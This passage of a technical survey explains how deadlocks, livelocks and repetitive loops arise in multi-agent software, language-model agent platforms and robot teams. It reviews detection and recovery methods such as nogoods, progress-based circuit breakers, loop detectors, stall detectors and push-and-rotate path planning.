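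Unlike a fixed lock order, this rule does not require agents to know in advance which resources they will need, but it refuses many harmless requests. B would have had to give way even if A had never wanted the database, because the rule compares ages without checking for a ring. As with optimistic concurrency control, an agent that gives way can lose much of its work, and it cannot take back an email it has already sent. A younger agent that retries at once will also keep getting refusals until the older one finishes, so it needs a cooldown as well.

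### Refusals that name the conflict

When several agents have to make choices that fit together, such as times for a set of meetings, a plain refusal doesn't show which choice to change. In the 1990s, Makoto Yokoo and colleagues addressed this with asynchronous backtracking, a method in which a refusal includes a list of the conflicting choices, called a "nogood".

Each agent has a fixed rank. It sends its choice to the lower-ranked agents it could conflict with, and they look for choices that fit. An agent with none left sends a nogood, which lists the combination of choices that caused the problem, to the lowest-ranked agent in that combination. That agent records the nogood and must not repeat its choice while the rest of the combination holds.

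For example, agents A, B and C, ranked in that order, are scheduling test runs at one or two o'clock. C shares equipment with both A and B, so it cannot run at the same hour as either of them. A and B can run at the same time. A and C can run at either hour, but B can run only at two.

| Step | Message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A chooses one o'clock and B chooses two, and both inform C | C has no hour left |
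| 2 | C to B: "A at one and B at two" is a nogood | B has no other hour, so the problem lies with A |
| 3 | B to A: "A at one" is a nogood | A moves to two o'clock and informs C |
| 4 | C chooses one o'clock | All three fit |

If C had merely refused B's choice, B could only have proposed two o'clock again. From the nogood, B learns that A's choice matters too, although A and B do not conflict directly. If B has already changed its choice when the nogood arrives, B can see that the listed choices no longer match the current ones and ignore the message.

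Without ranks, the agents could keep changing their choices forever. C might move to avoid A, B might move to avoid C, and A might move to avoid B, which could put C in conflict again. Ranks prevent this because the highest-ranked agent never adjusts to anyone else's choice. It changes only when it receives a nogood that lists its own choice alone, which permanently rules out that choice. Since it has a limited number of choices, it must either settle on one or run out, and running out proves that no solution exists. Once it has settled, the same argument applies to the second-ranked agent, and so on down the order.

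The agents may have to store a very large number of nogoods, and the search can take exponentially long in the worst case. Adeyanju (2015), in *Building a Truly Distributed Constraint Solver with JADE*, used penalties instead. The agents take turns in a fixed order to improve a random starting solution. When an agent finds no improvement but conflicts remain, it adds a penalty to its current choice and asks lower-ranked neighbours to do the same, which pushes the group towards other combinations. This uses less memory, but penalties cannot prove that a problem has no solution, so each agent stops after a set number of rounds, the equivalent of a retry limit.

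### Robots that ask for help again

A robot that needs helpers for a joint task has to combine several replies before it can act. In *Efficient Coordination and Synchronization of Multi-Robot Systems Under Recurring Linear Temporal Logic* (Peron, Fernandez-Ayala and colleagues, 2025), robots have tasks that repeat forever, such as patrolling a set of points. A few steps, such as loading or removing an object, need another robot's help.

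Before a joint step, a robot sends every other robot a list of the actions it needs help with, where they will take place, and how soon. For each action, every robot replies no, or yes with the time it could start. The requesting robot then picks a different helper for each action, so that the helpers' starting times are as close as possible to the planned time. If it needs two helpers in 40 seconds, and three robots could do either job after 35, 42 and 90 seconds, it picks the first two. It sends its decision to all the robots, and those it did not pick carry on with their own plans.

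If the replies don't cover every action, the robot takes none of the offers, so no helper has to wait while the robot looks for another. It stands idle for a fixed delay set by the designer, then sends the request again. During the delay it can still help other robots, so it isn't holding anything they need.

Peron and colleagues prove that every robot fulfils its repeating task if there is some finite time within which any request for help, whenever a robot makes it, finds enough helpers. They consider this assumption reasonable when joint steps are rare compared with everything else the robots do. In a laboratory test with nine robots and a simulation with ninety, the robots completed their joint steps, which is consistent with the assumption.

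The paper sets no retry limit and doesn't discuss what happens if the assumption fails. Under the published rules, the robot would then be stuck in a request loop, asking, standing idle and asking again forever, and would never finish the rest of its own task.

The assumption can fail even when a capable helper is regularly free. Suppose the only possible helper spends the first 50 seconds of every minute on joint work with other robots and is available for the last ten. A robot that asks every 20 seconds, starting at second 0, asks at seconds 0, 20 and 40 of every minute and is always refused. If it waited 25 seconds between requests, its third would come at second 50 and succeed. Repeating tasks can easily produce such patterns, and a random delay would keep the robot from getting stuck in one.

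The assumption also fails if no robot in the team has the right equipment, and then no delay helps. The requesting robot can't tell whether another robot is busy or lacks the equipment, because in either case the other robot answers no and gives a large placeholder number in place of a starting time. A busy robot could instead report when its current joint task should end, and a robot without the equipment could answer "never". The requester could then choose a useful time to ask again, or give up once all the others had answered "never".

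A second wait begins once the helpers have been found. Each helper sends a message when it is in place, and the requesting robot signals the start only after hearing from all of them. The proof assumes that every delay on the way is finite. If a helper breaks down, the others will wait in place indefinitely unless the designer adds a time limit.

### When every answer is no

Agents can also get stuck even when they all answer promptly and give reasons. In *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026) had six language-model reviewers judge six proposed methods for computers to reach agreement when some of them misbehave. All six methods met the formal requirements set in advance. Three reviewers ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three on GPT-4, and each had its own concern, such as proofs, cost or simplicity.

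Under the first decision rule, a single veto was enough to reject a proposal, and the reviewers rejected all six. They objected to the proofs of the efficient proposals and to the inefficiency of those with clear proofs. This was not a deadlock in the sense used here, because no one was waiting for anyone else, although the paper calls it one. But resubmitting the same proposals to the same reviewers would probably have produced the same vetoes.

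A negotiation is likely to end without agreement whenever many agents can each refuse a proposal. If six reviewers each approved 70% of proposals independently of one another, all six would approve a given proposal only about 12% of the time. With six proposals, there would be a 47% chance that none received unanimous approval.

The researchers then asked the reviewers to design a better rule together. Their rule drops a proposal if another scores at least as well with every reviewer and better with at least one, or if any reviewer scores it too far below their favourite. The remaining proposals go through a limited number of rounds, in which the support they need gradually falls. An objection counts only if it names a specific fault that others can check, and it blocks the proposal until the objector withdraws it or accepts an answer. The rule rejects any proposal that hasn't passed by the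 last round.

| Decision rule | Proposals accepted, out of six |
|---|---|
| Any reviewer can veto | 0 |
| The reviewers' own rule | 2 |
| The same rule after one revision | 3 |
| Average score of at least 0.6 | 6 |

Five of the six reviewers approved the revision, which adjusted the rule's settings, such as how far a proposal could fall short of a reviewer's favourite. The researchers had asked for a rule that would accept more proposals than the veto, so the rise from zero shows that the reviewers could follow this instruction. The researchers ran each rule only once.

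Averaging accepted everything because high scores can make up for a low one. A proposal that scores 0.7 with five reviewers and 0.1 with the sixth averages 0.6 and passes, even if the sixth reviewer has found a serious security flaw. Under the reviewers' own rule, that objection would stand until somebody answered it. Since all six proposals had already met the formal requirements, the experiment could not show how many bad proposals each rule would have let through.

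## Delegated tasks that repeat without making progress

An agent can get an answer to every request and still make no progress. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) studied a platform on which language-model agents build, test and repair software from a list of requirements. A scheduler splits each project into components, assigns the work on each to an agent, and sends failures back for repair. The platform's engineers recorded 147 incidents from 81 identified runs.

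In one case, an agent that was supposed to check finished work made the same tool call, with the same contents, 54 times in eleven minutes. Every call succeeded. The loop ended only when a person killed the run.

### Why counting errors misses the loop

Services often use a circuit breaker, which stops further requests after a set sign of trouble, usually a high error rate. Agyemang and colleagues' program, for example, pauses all requests when too many have failed. None of the 54 calls failed, so a breaker of this kind would not have stopped them. A time limit on each call would not have helped either, because the calls came about 12 seconds apart and none was slow. The platform did limit the number of steps, but it allowed more steps for bigger jobs, which left room for a long loop.

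Shaikh and colleagues describe repetition without progress as the main way tasks fail on their platform, with each action succeeding but no longer changing the outcome. They don't give a count for each type of failure, so "main" is their judgement.

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured such loops in several models on CodeGym, a benchmark whose tasks take many tool calls. It counted a run as looping if the agent repeated an earlier call and got the same result. In one task, an agent had to find online servers on a grid and mark each as visited. The agent searched three times without marking the server it had found, so each search returned the same coordinates.

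Across six models, 59.5% of the looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of the others. Hard tasks may cause both loops and failures, so the gap doesn't show how many failures the loops caused.

Loops became more common when the agents had to summarize their history to save space. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history and 57.3% with summaries. Chen and colleagues rebuilt 300 histories and sampled the model's next action with and without the record of its latest call. It repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. The missing record therefore explains part of the problem, but not the loops that occurred with the full history.

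### Breakers that look for progress

The platform now has breakers at five levels.

| Level | What trips the breaker |
|---|---|
| Tool calls | Four identical calls |
| One agent's session | Four turns that bring no new information and change nothing |
| One failure | The same failure returns too many times |
| One component | Its repairs use up their budget |
| The whole run | The run reaches an overall limit |

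The first rule would have stopped the checking agent within a minute. The limit per component keeps a component with many different faults from using up repairs indefinitely, and the limit per failure keeps one recurring fault from using all the attempts that the other faults need.

An earlier session-level rule treated an agent as wandering if it reread a file after editing it, even though the agent was checking its own work. The platform now compares the file's contents and counts rereading as progress only if they have changed.

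*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that kept trying to read a file that did not exist. A cap on the number of rounds took too long to stop it, so its developers added a check that turns each tool name and its arguments into a short code and looks for repeats among the last 20 calls. This check catches a loop within three repetitions.

OpenHands' *agent stuck detector*, part of a toolkit for building coding agents, looks for four identical calls with identical results, or three if the results are errors. It also flags an agent that alternates between the same two calls for six cycles. *Tool-loop detection* in OpenClaw, another agent program, compares only the tool and its arguments. On the third identical call in a row, it adds an instruction for the model to change its approach, and on the 20th it ends the turn. Any different call resets the count,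 so it never detects an agent that alternates between two calls.

Some identical calls are legitimate. Suppose an agent starts a ten-minute build and checks on it every minute. The first few answers are all "still running", so a rule that stops an agent after four identical calls and results would stop this one in the fourth minute, even though nothing is wrong. OpenClaw avoids this by exempting tools meant for polling or waiting. A rule that compares results literally can also miss a real loop if a tool prints the current time in each result, because no two results match.

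Repetition, loosely defined, is a poor sign of failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a paper on language-model agents that carry out investigations, found repeated steps in 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones, and suggests that some repetition is a natural part of exploring a problem. Chen and colleagues may have found a link between repetition and failure because they used a stricter definition, which required the same call and the same result.

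### What happens after the breaker trips

Blocking a repeated call avoids running it again, but the agent may still fail to find another approach. Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that refused calls the agent had already made and returned the earlier result instead. Qwen3-8B still tried to repeat a call in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the blocker (69.8%). Its success rate was also nearly the same, at 25.3% with the blocker and 25.1% without it.

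A specific instruction worked better in *RADAgent* (2026), a system in which open-source models run the steps of a genetic analysis. The models tended to repeat a tool call after finishing a step because they didn't recognize that it was done. When the system detected this, it told the model to write its summary. This stopped the loop in 12 of 14 cases, and a cap on the number of calls ended the other two.

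The two results are compatible. RADAgent's models had usually finished the work and only needed to stop, so the message gave them the right next step. The CodeGym agents were in the middle of a task, and a refusal did not identify the step they had missed.

Chen and colleagues trained models on their own loops. When an agent repeated a call and later broke out of the loop, they used the repeated call as an example of what to avoid and the first different, non-repeating call as an example of what to prefer. This required no correct answers and no judgement of whether the task had succeeded. Training cut the share of Qwen3-8B's runs that looped from 57.3% to 6.1% and its steps per task from 15 to 4.7, but its success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. The larger Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. The smaller model still failed about as often, but in fewer steps, which saves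 money but shows that looping was not its main weakness.

### A progress signal that could not change

The platform's progress breakers caused a new failure. When an agent's repair failed, a stall detector compared the identifiers in the failure report with those from earlier rounds. If they stayed the same for three rounds, it marked the repair as stalled.

For one class of failure, the only identifier was the name of the failed check, such as "component tests". That name is the same whether five tests fail or one does, so the detector declared every such repair stalled on the third round, even if it was making progress.

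A second mechanism should have prevented this. The platform gives an agent back some of its repair budget if the number of problems falls. But it counted problems by the same identifiers, and one check name always counts as one problem, so the number could never fall.

In one run, all six components were working and the platform had begun testing them together, but by the end only three were left. The repair of the most advanced component had been improving each round. Its tests first crashed before starting, then five failed, then only two, both because of one missing dictionary key. The detector stopped the repair at that point.

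Shaikh and colleagues replayed other kinds of repair and found two more that relied on constant identifiers and would also have failed on their third round. They conclude that developers must show that a progress signal can change before relying on it.

The corrected detector ignores identifiers that a repair method always repeats and uses the detailed test output when nothing else is left. Both mechanisms now use the same evidence. The engineers tested the correction by undoing each part in turn. Without the identifier filter, the detector again stopped a replayed repair that was improving, and without the test output as a fallback, it never stopped a repair that was stuck. A progress signal can therefore fail in either direction, and a test with only improving repairs or only stuck ones would have missed one of these failures.

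One run after these changes took almost five hours. The detector reported a stall 23 times, and three times the platform allowed an extra round with a stronger model instead of giving up on the repair. The joint tests failed in nine scheduling cycles in a row, but a second attempt passed all 21 required checks. Shaikh and colleagues chose this run as an example of the system working, so it shows that such a recovery is possible but gives little indication of how often it happens.

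### Guards that reject correct work

The faulty stall detector was one of twelve incidents in which the platform's own guards blocked correct work. In each, the component failed permanently or the agents used up their repair budget. The agents tried to comply, but nothing they could do would satisfy the guard, so they got the same rejection each time.

In the most expensive case, the platform misdiagnosed a fault and let the agent read and change only the files named in the diagnosis, which did not include the faulty file. The agent took 107 turns without one accepted edit.

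Another guard called the finished services without the identity information that a gateway normally adds to each request. The services correctly refused the calls, and the guard reported this as a fault. The agents tried to fix the reported fault six times in about an hour, and the guard returned the same report each time. A third guard rejected 16 edits across four services for using a programming pattern that the framework's documentation recommends.

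A guard that correctly detects a real error can still send the repair to the wrong agent. In one incident, two components caused a failure, but the platform asked the agents responsible for five components to fix it. The other three components had been working, and their agents broke them. The platform had chosen agents whose components had tests for the failing feature, but a component can have such a test without having caused the failure.

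Earlier attempts can also make a task impossible. In one case, an event log sat outside the workspace that the platform cleans between attempts. A test expected one event, but the log held three because it still had entries from earlier attempts. The component's code was correct, but it could not pass until those entries were removed.

The engineers changed the platform so that, at startup, it runs 13 of its guards on samples of work known to be correct and refuses to start if any guard rejects one. This takes about 36 milliseconds. The platform also now grants an agent access to a file after refusing it twice, because an agent that keeps naming a file may know something the diagnosis missed. In one later run, it did this five times, including once for the file that had led to the loss of a component the day before.

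Lifting a limit after repeated requests makes sense when the limit is based on a guess about where a fault lies. It would be a bad rule for a guard that keeps agents out of files containing passwords, since an agent could get past it by asking three times.

The agents would also benefit from clearer refusals. The platform gives the same fatal refusal when a repair has stalled, when its budget has run out, and when another process is already doing the same repair. In the last case, the system is working and the agent should leave the job alone. Shaikh and colleagues have specified separate refusals for these cases but have not yet built them.

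Cursor's loop detector can trip falsely too. In *[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection*, a report on Cursor's support forum, a user asked a model to write out an internet address in binary. The address contains a run of more than 80 zeros, and the detector cut the answer off. The support reply called this a likely false positive and suggested asking for the digits in groups of eight. In another thread, *Connectivity issues abruptly break running streams of changes*, support staff wrote that long tasks with many changes can also trip the detector wrongly. These individual complaints don't show how often the detector is wrong.

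The evidence from *Agent Mesh* has similar limits. It covers one platform, and its builders also diagnosed the failures. They confirmed many of the causes by undoing a fix and watching the failure return. But they ran no controlled comparison, and the platform was changing in other ways at the same time, so nobody can say how much the new breakers helped. Engineers are also more likely to record striking failures than routine ones. A platform with many guards has more chances to block correct work than a permissive one, so the twelve cases may not be typical of other systems.

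### Searching code for loops without a limit

Some loops are visible in a program's code before anyone runs it. The scan by Hou and colleagues, introduced in the first section, searched 6,549 agent projects for them in July 2026. The tool first reads the Python code and lists the parts that matter for a loop: model calls, tool calls, additions to stored text, conditions for continuing, and limits. It also recognizes eight common agent frameworks, because a developer can create a loop through a framework's settings without writing one in the code.

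The tool then draws a graph with an arrow wherever one step can lead to another. Cycles are normal in this graph, unlike in a wait-for graph, because nearly every agent calls the model, uses a tool and calls the model again. The tool keeps only the cycles that the program can reach and that either repeat something costly or keep adding to stored text.

Finally, the tool checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. Suppose an agent may take at most ten turns, but an outer loop restarts it whenever a reviewer rejects its work. Each restart allows ten more turns, so the limit doesn't bound the outer loop. A condition such as "stop when the model no longer calls a tool" doesn't count as a limit either, because it depends on what the model does.

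This left 340 candidates in 264 projects. A language model filtered out the ones that looked harmless, leaving 74 reports. The researchers confirmed 68 of these by hand, in 47 projects.

| What repeats without an effective limit | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error or rejection | 17 | 10 |
| Tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations between agents | 14 | 13 |
| Steps in a workflow | 9 | 8 |
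| Messages that start the agent again | 7 | 2 |
| Delegation, or evaluation that restarts an agent | 5 | 4 |

LiteRAG had a typical retry loop. Its planner prompted a model for a plan, and if the program couldn't parse the reply, it discarded the error and prompted the model again, with no limit on the number of tries. In an assistant published by Nvidia, when the model returns an empty reply, the program adds "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again.

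All six false reports involved a real cycle with a limit that the tool had failed to trace, such as a framework's default of three rounds. The tool also missed at least seven real failures, which Hou and colleagues found by checking what two other methods had flagged. One of those methods, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found 50 of the 68 confirmed failures, but it raised 140 alerts and hit a time limit or an error in 75 of the 264 projects. This comparison favours the tool, because the 68 include only failures that it had found. The tool's results also vary between runs, because its language model doesn't always filter candidates the same way. Three runs on the same candidates kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures.

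A scan like this cannot detect whether an agent is making progress. The agent that made 54 identical calls had a step limit, so a tool that looks for missing limits would have nothing to report. The scan can also miss limits and loops in custom code, and it covers only Python.

In one test by Shapira and colleagues, a person who did not own the agents asked two of them to relay each other's messages. The agents replied to each other for at least nine days, until their owner stepped in, and used about 60,000 tokens (the units of text that models process). That is under 7,000 tokens a day, too few to trigger most spending alarms. A breaker that looks for identical calls would also miss the exchange if the agents worded each message differently, but a limit on the number of turns would have ended it.

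### Negotiators that repeat old offers

A rule for measuring progress can create a loop if it leaves out one kind of progress. This happened in a negotiation strategy called MiCRO ("minimal concession in reply to new offers"). A MiCRO agent ranks every possible deal by how good it is for itself and offers the best one first. It moves one step down the list only if its opponent has made at least as many different offers as it has. Otherwise it repeats an old offer, so that it never concedes more than the other side.

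Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025), in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, extended the strategy to three or more agents. The agents take turns accepting the latest offer or making another, and a deal needs everyone's acceptance. An agent makes a new offer only if no other agent has made fewer offers. If it instead compared itself with the agent that had made the most offers, two agents could keep conceding to each other while a third conceded nothing.

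Suppose agents A and C have each made three different offers and B has made two.

| Turn | What the agent does | Offers counted for A, B and C | The same, if acceptances count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Repeats an old offer, because B is behind | 3, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 3 |
| B | Accepts A's offer, which it likes better than its own next one | 3, 2, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
| C | Rejects A's offer | 3, 2, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |

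Under the original count, C must now repeat an old offer because B is still behind, and A must do the same on the next turn. If B prefers all of A's old offers to its own next one, B keeps accepting them, C keeps rejecting them, and nobody makes a new offer before the deadline. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues call this a deadlock, though in the terms used here it is a livelock, since all three agents keep acting.

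B had conceded by accepting a worse deal than its favourites, but the rule counted only proposals. The corrected rule counts every different offer that an agent has made or accepted. B's acceptance then brings its count level with the others', so C and A can make new offers again. The original version for two agents never had this problem, because the first acceptance ends the negotiation.

The corrected strategy averaged 81.4 out of 100 against the winners of three earlier negotiation competitions, which scored 80.5, 79.6 and 75.8. Its lead over the second-placed agent is small enough to be due to chance. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues did not run the uncorrected version, so the scores can't be used to tell how often the loop would have occurred. The correction doesn't help against an opponent that neither accepts anything nor makes new offers. MiCRO will then repeat its old offers until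 time runs out, as its designers intended, because otherwise it would have to make all the concessions itself.

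## Robots blocked at a doorway and the solver that reorders them

Unlike a software agent, a robot can't release everything it holds, because it always occupies some part of the floor. Suppose two groups of robots want to change rooms through one narrow doorway. Many mobile robots use reciprocal avoidance, in which each robot observes its neighbours' positions and speeds and steers aside just far enough to avoid a collision if the others do the same. This works well in open space, but the doorway leaves no room to steer aside. *Distributed Multi-agent Navigation Based on Reciprocal Collision Avoidance* (Dergachev and Yakovlev, 2021) describes how the robots slow to a stop to avoid hitting each other and then stay there. *FASTFUNNELS* (2026) gives the same reason why many multi-robot systems slow down in narrow spaces.

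All four conditions for deadlock hold, as they did for the cars around the city block, but here two robots that want each other's places are enough. A robot can give up its place only by moving to another, so one of them has to back up, and the robots behind it may have to back up first. Under reciprocal avoidance, every robot follows the same rule, which doesn't determine which one should back up. If they all did, they could meet again in the doorway and end up in a livelock.

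### Detecting the jam

In *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) let robots avoid each other individually most of the time and plan jointly only for a group that is stuck. Each robot has a route of waypoints on a known map, and a learned policy steers it from one waypoint to the next. They trained this policy by trial and error, rewarding it for getting closer to the goal and penalizing it for collisions and near misses.

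A detector runs alongside the policy, and any one of three signs triggers an alarm.

| Sign | When a robot raises the alarm |
|---|---|
| Slow neighbours | It has been slow lately, and so has a neighbour that is not advancing |
| Overdue waypoint | It has been heading for the same waypoint for too long |
| Collision risk | It and another robot are each other's most urgent risk, and they will soon be at their closest or will pass too near each other |

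In simple form, the test for slow neighbours is:

average speed of robot i < v, and for some neighbour j, average speed of j < v and progress of j ≤ 0

The averages cover the last K time steps, and v is a low speed chosen by the designer. Progress is the part of a robot's velocity that points towards its next waypoint, so it is zero when the robot stands still and negative when it moves away. Suppose v is 0.1 metres per second, and robot A's progress has averaged 0.05 while its neighbour B's has averaged 0.02. A raises the alarm if B is now standing still, but not if B is creeping forward.

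Requiring a slow neighbour rules out robots that have stopped for reasons of their own, such as a fault. Dergachev and Yakovlev, whose design Wang and colleagues built on, used a test of this kind without the progress condition. A slow robot asked its neighbours for their average speeds and declared a deadlock if any of them was slow too. Robots averaged their speed over 250 steps and counted as slow below one hundredth of top speed. A robot that had been moving at top speed would have to stand still for 248 steps before it counted as slow, long enough to have crossed nearly 25 cells of the map.

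The collision-risk test can react sooner, but it is prone to false alarms because it calculates when two robots will be closest to each other, whether or not they will collide. Suppose two robots drive towards each other at one metre per second each, in lanes three metres apart. When they are two metres apart along the road, they are one second from their closest point. If the designer set the limit at two seconds, the test could raise an alarm even though the robots would pass safely.

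### Why the alarm needs a cooldown

After a robot raises an alarm, a cooldown stops it from raising another for a set number of steps. This spaces out calls for a joint plan, just as cooldowns spaced out requests in the job queue. Wang and colleagues also lock the group for a set time so that robots don't keep switching in and out of it.

Suppose the joint plan sends four robots through the doorway one after another, and the last has to wait ten seconds for its turn. Because it and the robot waiting beside it are both slow, with a three-second cooldown and no lock it could raise a new alarm while the first plan was still working. The new plan might put the robots in a different order and send back one that was already halfway through the doorway. If this happened repeatedly, the replanning itself would cause a livelock.

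Dergachev and Yakovlev instead have each robot report its top speed to the others while it follows a joint plan, whatever its real speed. This keeps the pauses in the plan out of the average speed and so prevents a false deadlock alarm just after the group breaks up.

If the cooldown is too long, robots may be stuck in a real jam and unable to report it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a run lasted at most 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds, so if the first plan failed to clear the doorway, a 60-second cooldown would use up most of the remaining time. But each robot has its own cooldown, so a neighbour that hasn't raised an alarm recently can still do so.

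A reasonable cooldown would be a little longer than a joint plan normally takes. Starting the cooldown when the plan ends would be better, because nobody would have to guess how long the plan will last. Wang and colleagues give no values for the cooldown or the lock and did not compare different lengths, so their results don't show how sensitive the method is to either.

### Planning for the whole group

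After an alarm, a local solver plans for the robots near the jam. "Local" means that the solver covers a small group in one area, not that one robot decides alone.

The method draws a rectangle around the group, adds a margin and divides this cropped map into cells. Each robot starts from the cell nearest to it, and its target is the cell that best matches its next waypoint. The solver finds a sequence of moves that brings every robot to its target. Each robot then receives its moves as a list of closely spaced waypoints and follows them using the same learned policy as before. Robots outside the group carry on as usual. When the group has finished, its robots return to their original routes.

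The robots don't need a central computer. In Dergachev and Yakovlev's version, they exchange positions and goals, and each one plans moves for the whole group, then carries out its own. The plans match because every robot has the same information and the solver uses no randomness. The language models at the dining table also made identical calculations, but they deadlocked because each chose only its own move.

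The solver that Wang and colleagues use is push-and-rotate, which de Wilde, ter Mors and Witteveen, in *Push and Rotate*, describe in full. It brings robots to their targets one at a time, along a shortest path, and has three ways to deal with a robot in the way:

- Push: it shifts the blocking robot, and any robots behind it, along a path towards an empty cell.
- Swap: if pushing fails, for example because the blocking robot is already at its target, it brings both robots to a junction, where they change places.
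- Rotate: if robots form a ring in which each wants the next one's cell, it moves them all forward by one.

Two robots blocking each other at a doorway must swap places. Suppose robot A stands at a junction and needs to go west, while robot B stands in the cell to the west and needs to go east. The cells east and south of the junction are empty.

| Move | West | Junction | East | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
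| Start | B | A | – | – |
| A moves south | B | – | – | A |
| B moves to the junction | – | B | – | A |
| B moves east | – | – | B | A |
| A moves to the junction | – | A | B | – |
| A moves west | A | – | B | – |

A has to move away from its goal first, which reciprocal avoidance would never make it do. Both empty cells are necessary. If another robot were parked in the east cell, B would get as far as the junction and then block A's way out.

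### What the guarantee assumes

De Wilde and colleagues proved that push-and-rotate finds a solution whenever one exists on a map with at least two empty cells. Wang and colleagues use this result to prove that their method clears a jam in a finite number of steps. Their proof applies when every connected part of the cropped map has at least two empty cells and the problem on that map is solvable.

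Some problems need more than two empty cells to be solvable. Robots on opposite sides of a corridor can change places only if the map has at least two more empty cells than the corridor's length, so a corridor of length ten requires at least twelve. Cropping the map can therefore make a solvable problem unsolvable by cutting off free space the robots need to manoeuvre. A wider margin helps, but it gives the solver a larger problem.

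The proof also assumes that the learned policy will follow the new waypoints to the end. It cites the robots' limited speed, but a top speed doesn't ensure that a robot arrives. The method also merges a robot's consecutive waits into one when it turns the plan into waypoints. A robot that should have waited for five moves might then set off early, and the learned policy would have to resolve the conflict. The guarantee therefore holds for the plan on the grid but is weaker for the robots that carry it out.

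If the solver finds no plan, Dergachev and Yakovlev's robots go back to ordinary avoidance, which probably leaves them stuck. Neither paper limits how often robots may report the same jam, so they could repeat the cycle until the run ends.

### Results at doorways and corridors

Wang and colleagues simulated a doorway 1.5 metres wide and a corridor of the same width, five metres long. Equal groups of robots started on opposite sides and had to change places. A run succeeded only if every robot reached its goal within 1,000 steps without a collision. The only baseline was the same learned policy without the detector and solver.

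| Layout | Robots | Learned policy alone | With detector and push-and-rotate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway | 4 | 15.63% | 100% |
| Doorway | 6 | 47.95% | 98.44% |
| Doorway | 8 | 39.34% | 95.45% |
| Corridor | 4 | 8.82% | 100% |
| Corridor | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Corridor | 8 | 0% | 100% |

The gain is large enough to be convincing despite some doubts about the numbers. The paper reports 100 runs per setting, but it also gives success rates of 15.63% and 98.44%, and 100 runs can only produce whole percentages. Those rates would fit 5 successes in 32 runs and 63 in 64, so some settings probably had fewer runs.

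The learned policy was also a weak baseline. The robots were 0.4 metres across, so two could have passed side by side through a 1.5-metre gap, but the policy stopped in places where there was room. A better policy might have needed less help. The tests don't compare the method with Dergachev and Yakovlev's original method or with a simpler remedy, such as having one robot back up after a random delay.

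The paper is also unclear about how small the groups were. One passage describes the smallest possible group around a risky pair, and another includes every robot within sensing range. That range was five metres, the length of the corridor, so a group may often have included most of the team.

Wang and colleagues proved that the number of moves grows at a moderate rate (as a polynomial) with the size of the map and the group, but they did not measure computing time. The closest figure comes from Dergachev and Yakovlev, who gave each solver one second. Push-and-rotate always found a plan in that time. They then ran a second solver that looks for shorter routes and used its plan if it finished in time, which it often did not.

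In the simulations, up to 40 robots followed a reciprocal avoidance rule instead of a learned policy. On a map with two halls and three narrow gaps between them, 40 robots succeeded in 99% of runs with the local solver and in none without it. On a map with wide spaces between the obstacles, the solver made almost no difference. With 40 robots and a single gap, a run needed about six joint plans, each covering 32 robots on average. In a building with many small rooms, it needed 95 plans, each covering about ten robots.

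*PC2P* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds a local solver to a much stronger learned policy. Its detector counts a robot as stuck if it has stood still or gone back and forth between two cells over the last four steps. It calls the solver only if all of a stuck robot's neighbours are also stuck or have already reached their goals. The solver raised the success rate from 67% to 77% with 256 robots on one map, and from 42% to 56% with 512 on a larger map. These gains are probably closer to what a designer should expect from adding a solver to a good policy than the jump from 0% to 100% in the corridor.

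### A chain of requests

Push-and-rotate requires every robot's position and target before any robot moves. *Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding* (Okumura, Machida and colleagues, 2019) introduced a lighter method, PIBT, which plans one step at a time through requests between neighbours.

Every robot has a priority, which rises by one at each step until the robot reaches its goal and then drops back to almost zero. At each step, the robots choose their next cells in order of priority:

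1. The robot with the highest priority picks the cell that brings it closest to its goal.
2. If another robot is standing there and hasn't yet chosen, the first robot asks it to move. The second robot inherits the first one's priority for this step, so it can ask a third robot to move in turn.
3. A robot that receives a request may choose any cell that nobody has reserved, except the one the asking robot is in, since two robots cannot pass through each other.
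4. A robot that finds a cell accepts the request. One that has no cell left refuses and stays where it is.
5. A robot whose request meets a refusal tries its next-best cell. If it runs out of cells, it sends a refusal back to the robot that asked it.

Without the inherited priority, a low-priority robot could get stuck between a high-priority robot that needs its cell and a medium-priority robot that does not have to let it out. The refusals are necessary because a chain of requests can lead to a dead end, as Okumura and colleagues illustrate with seven robots.

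| Stage | Requests and replies |
|---|---|
| 1 | Robot 7 asks 6, which asks 5, which asks 4, which asks 3 |
| 2 | Robot 3 has nowhere to go and refuses |
| 3 | Robot 4 has no other cell and refuses as well |
| 4 | Robot 5 asks robot 1 instead, which asks robot 2 |
| 5 | Robot 2 has a free cell and accepts, and the acceptance passes back through 1, 5 and 6 to 7 |

Robots 7, 6, 5, 1 and 2 then move at the same time, while 3 and 4 stay put. Each robot chooses only once per step and sends at most one reply, so their messages cannot loop within a step.

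Okumura and colleagues proved that every robot will eventually reach its goal if any two neighbouring cells on the map lie on a loop. The robot with the highest priority always gets the cell it wants. Even if robots fill the whole loop, its request can travel around to the last robot, which moves into the cell that the first one is leaving. The leading robot therefore advances at every step until it arrives. Its priority then drops, and another robot takes the lead. No robot waits forever, for much the same reason that the oldest agent eventually gets its lock under the wait-die rule. The proof limits the total time to the longest distance on the map multiplied by the number of robots, which is 3,000 steps for 50 robots and a longest distance of 60 steps.

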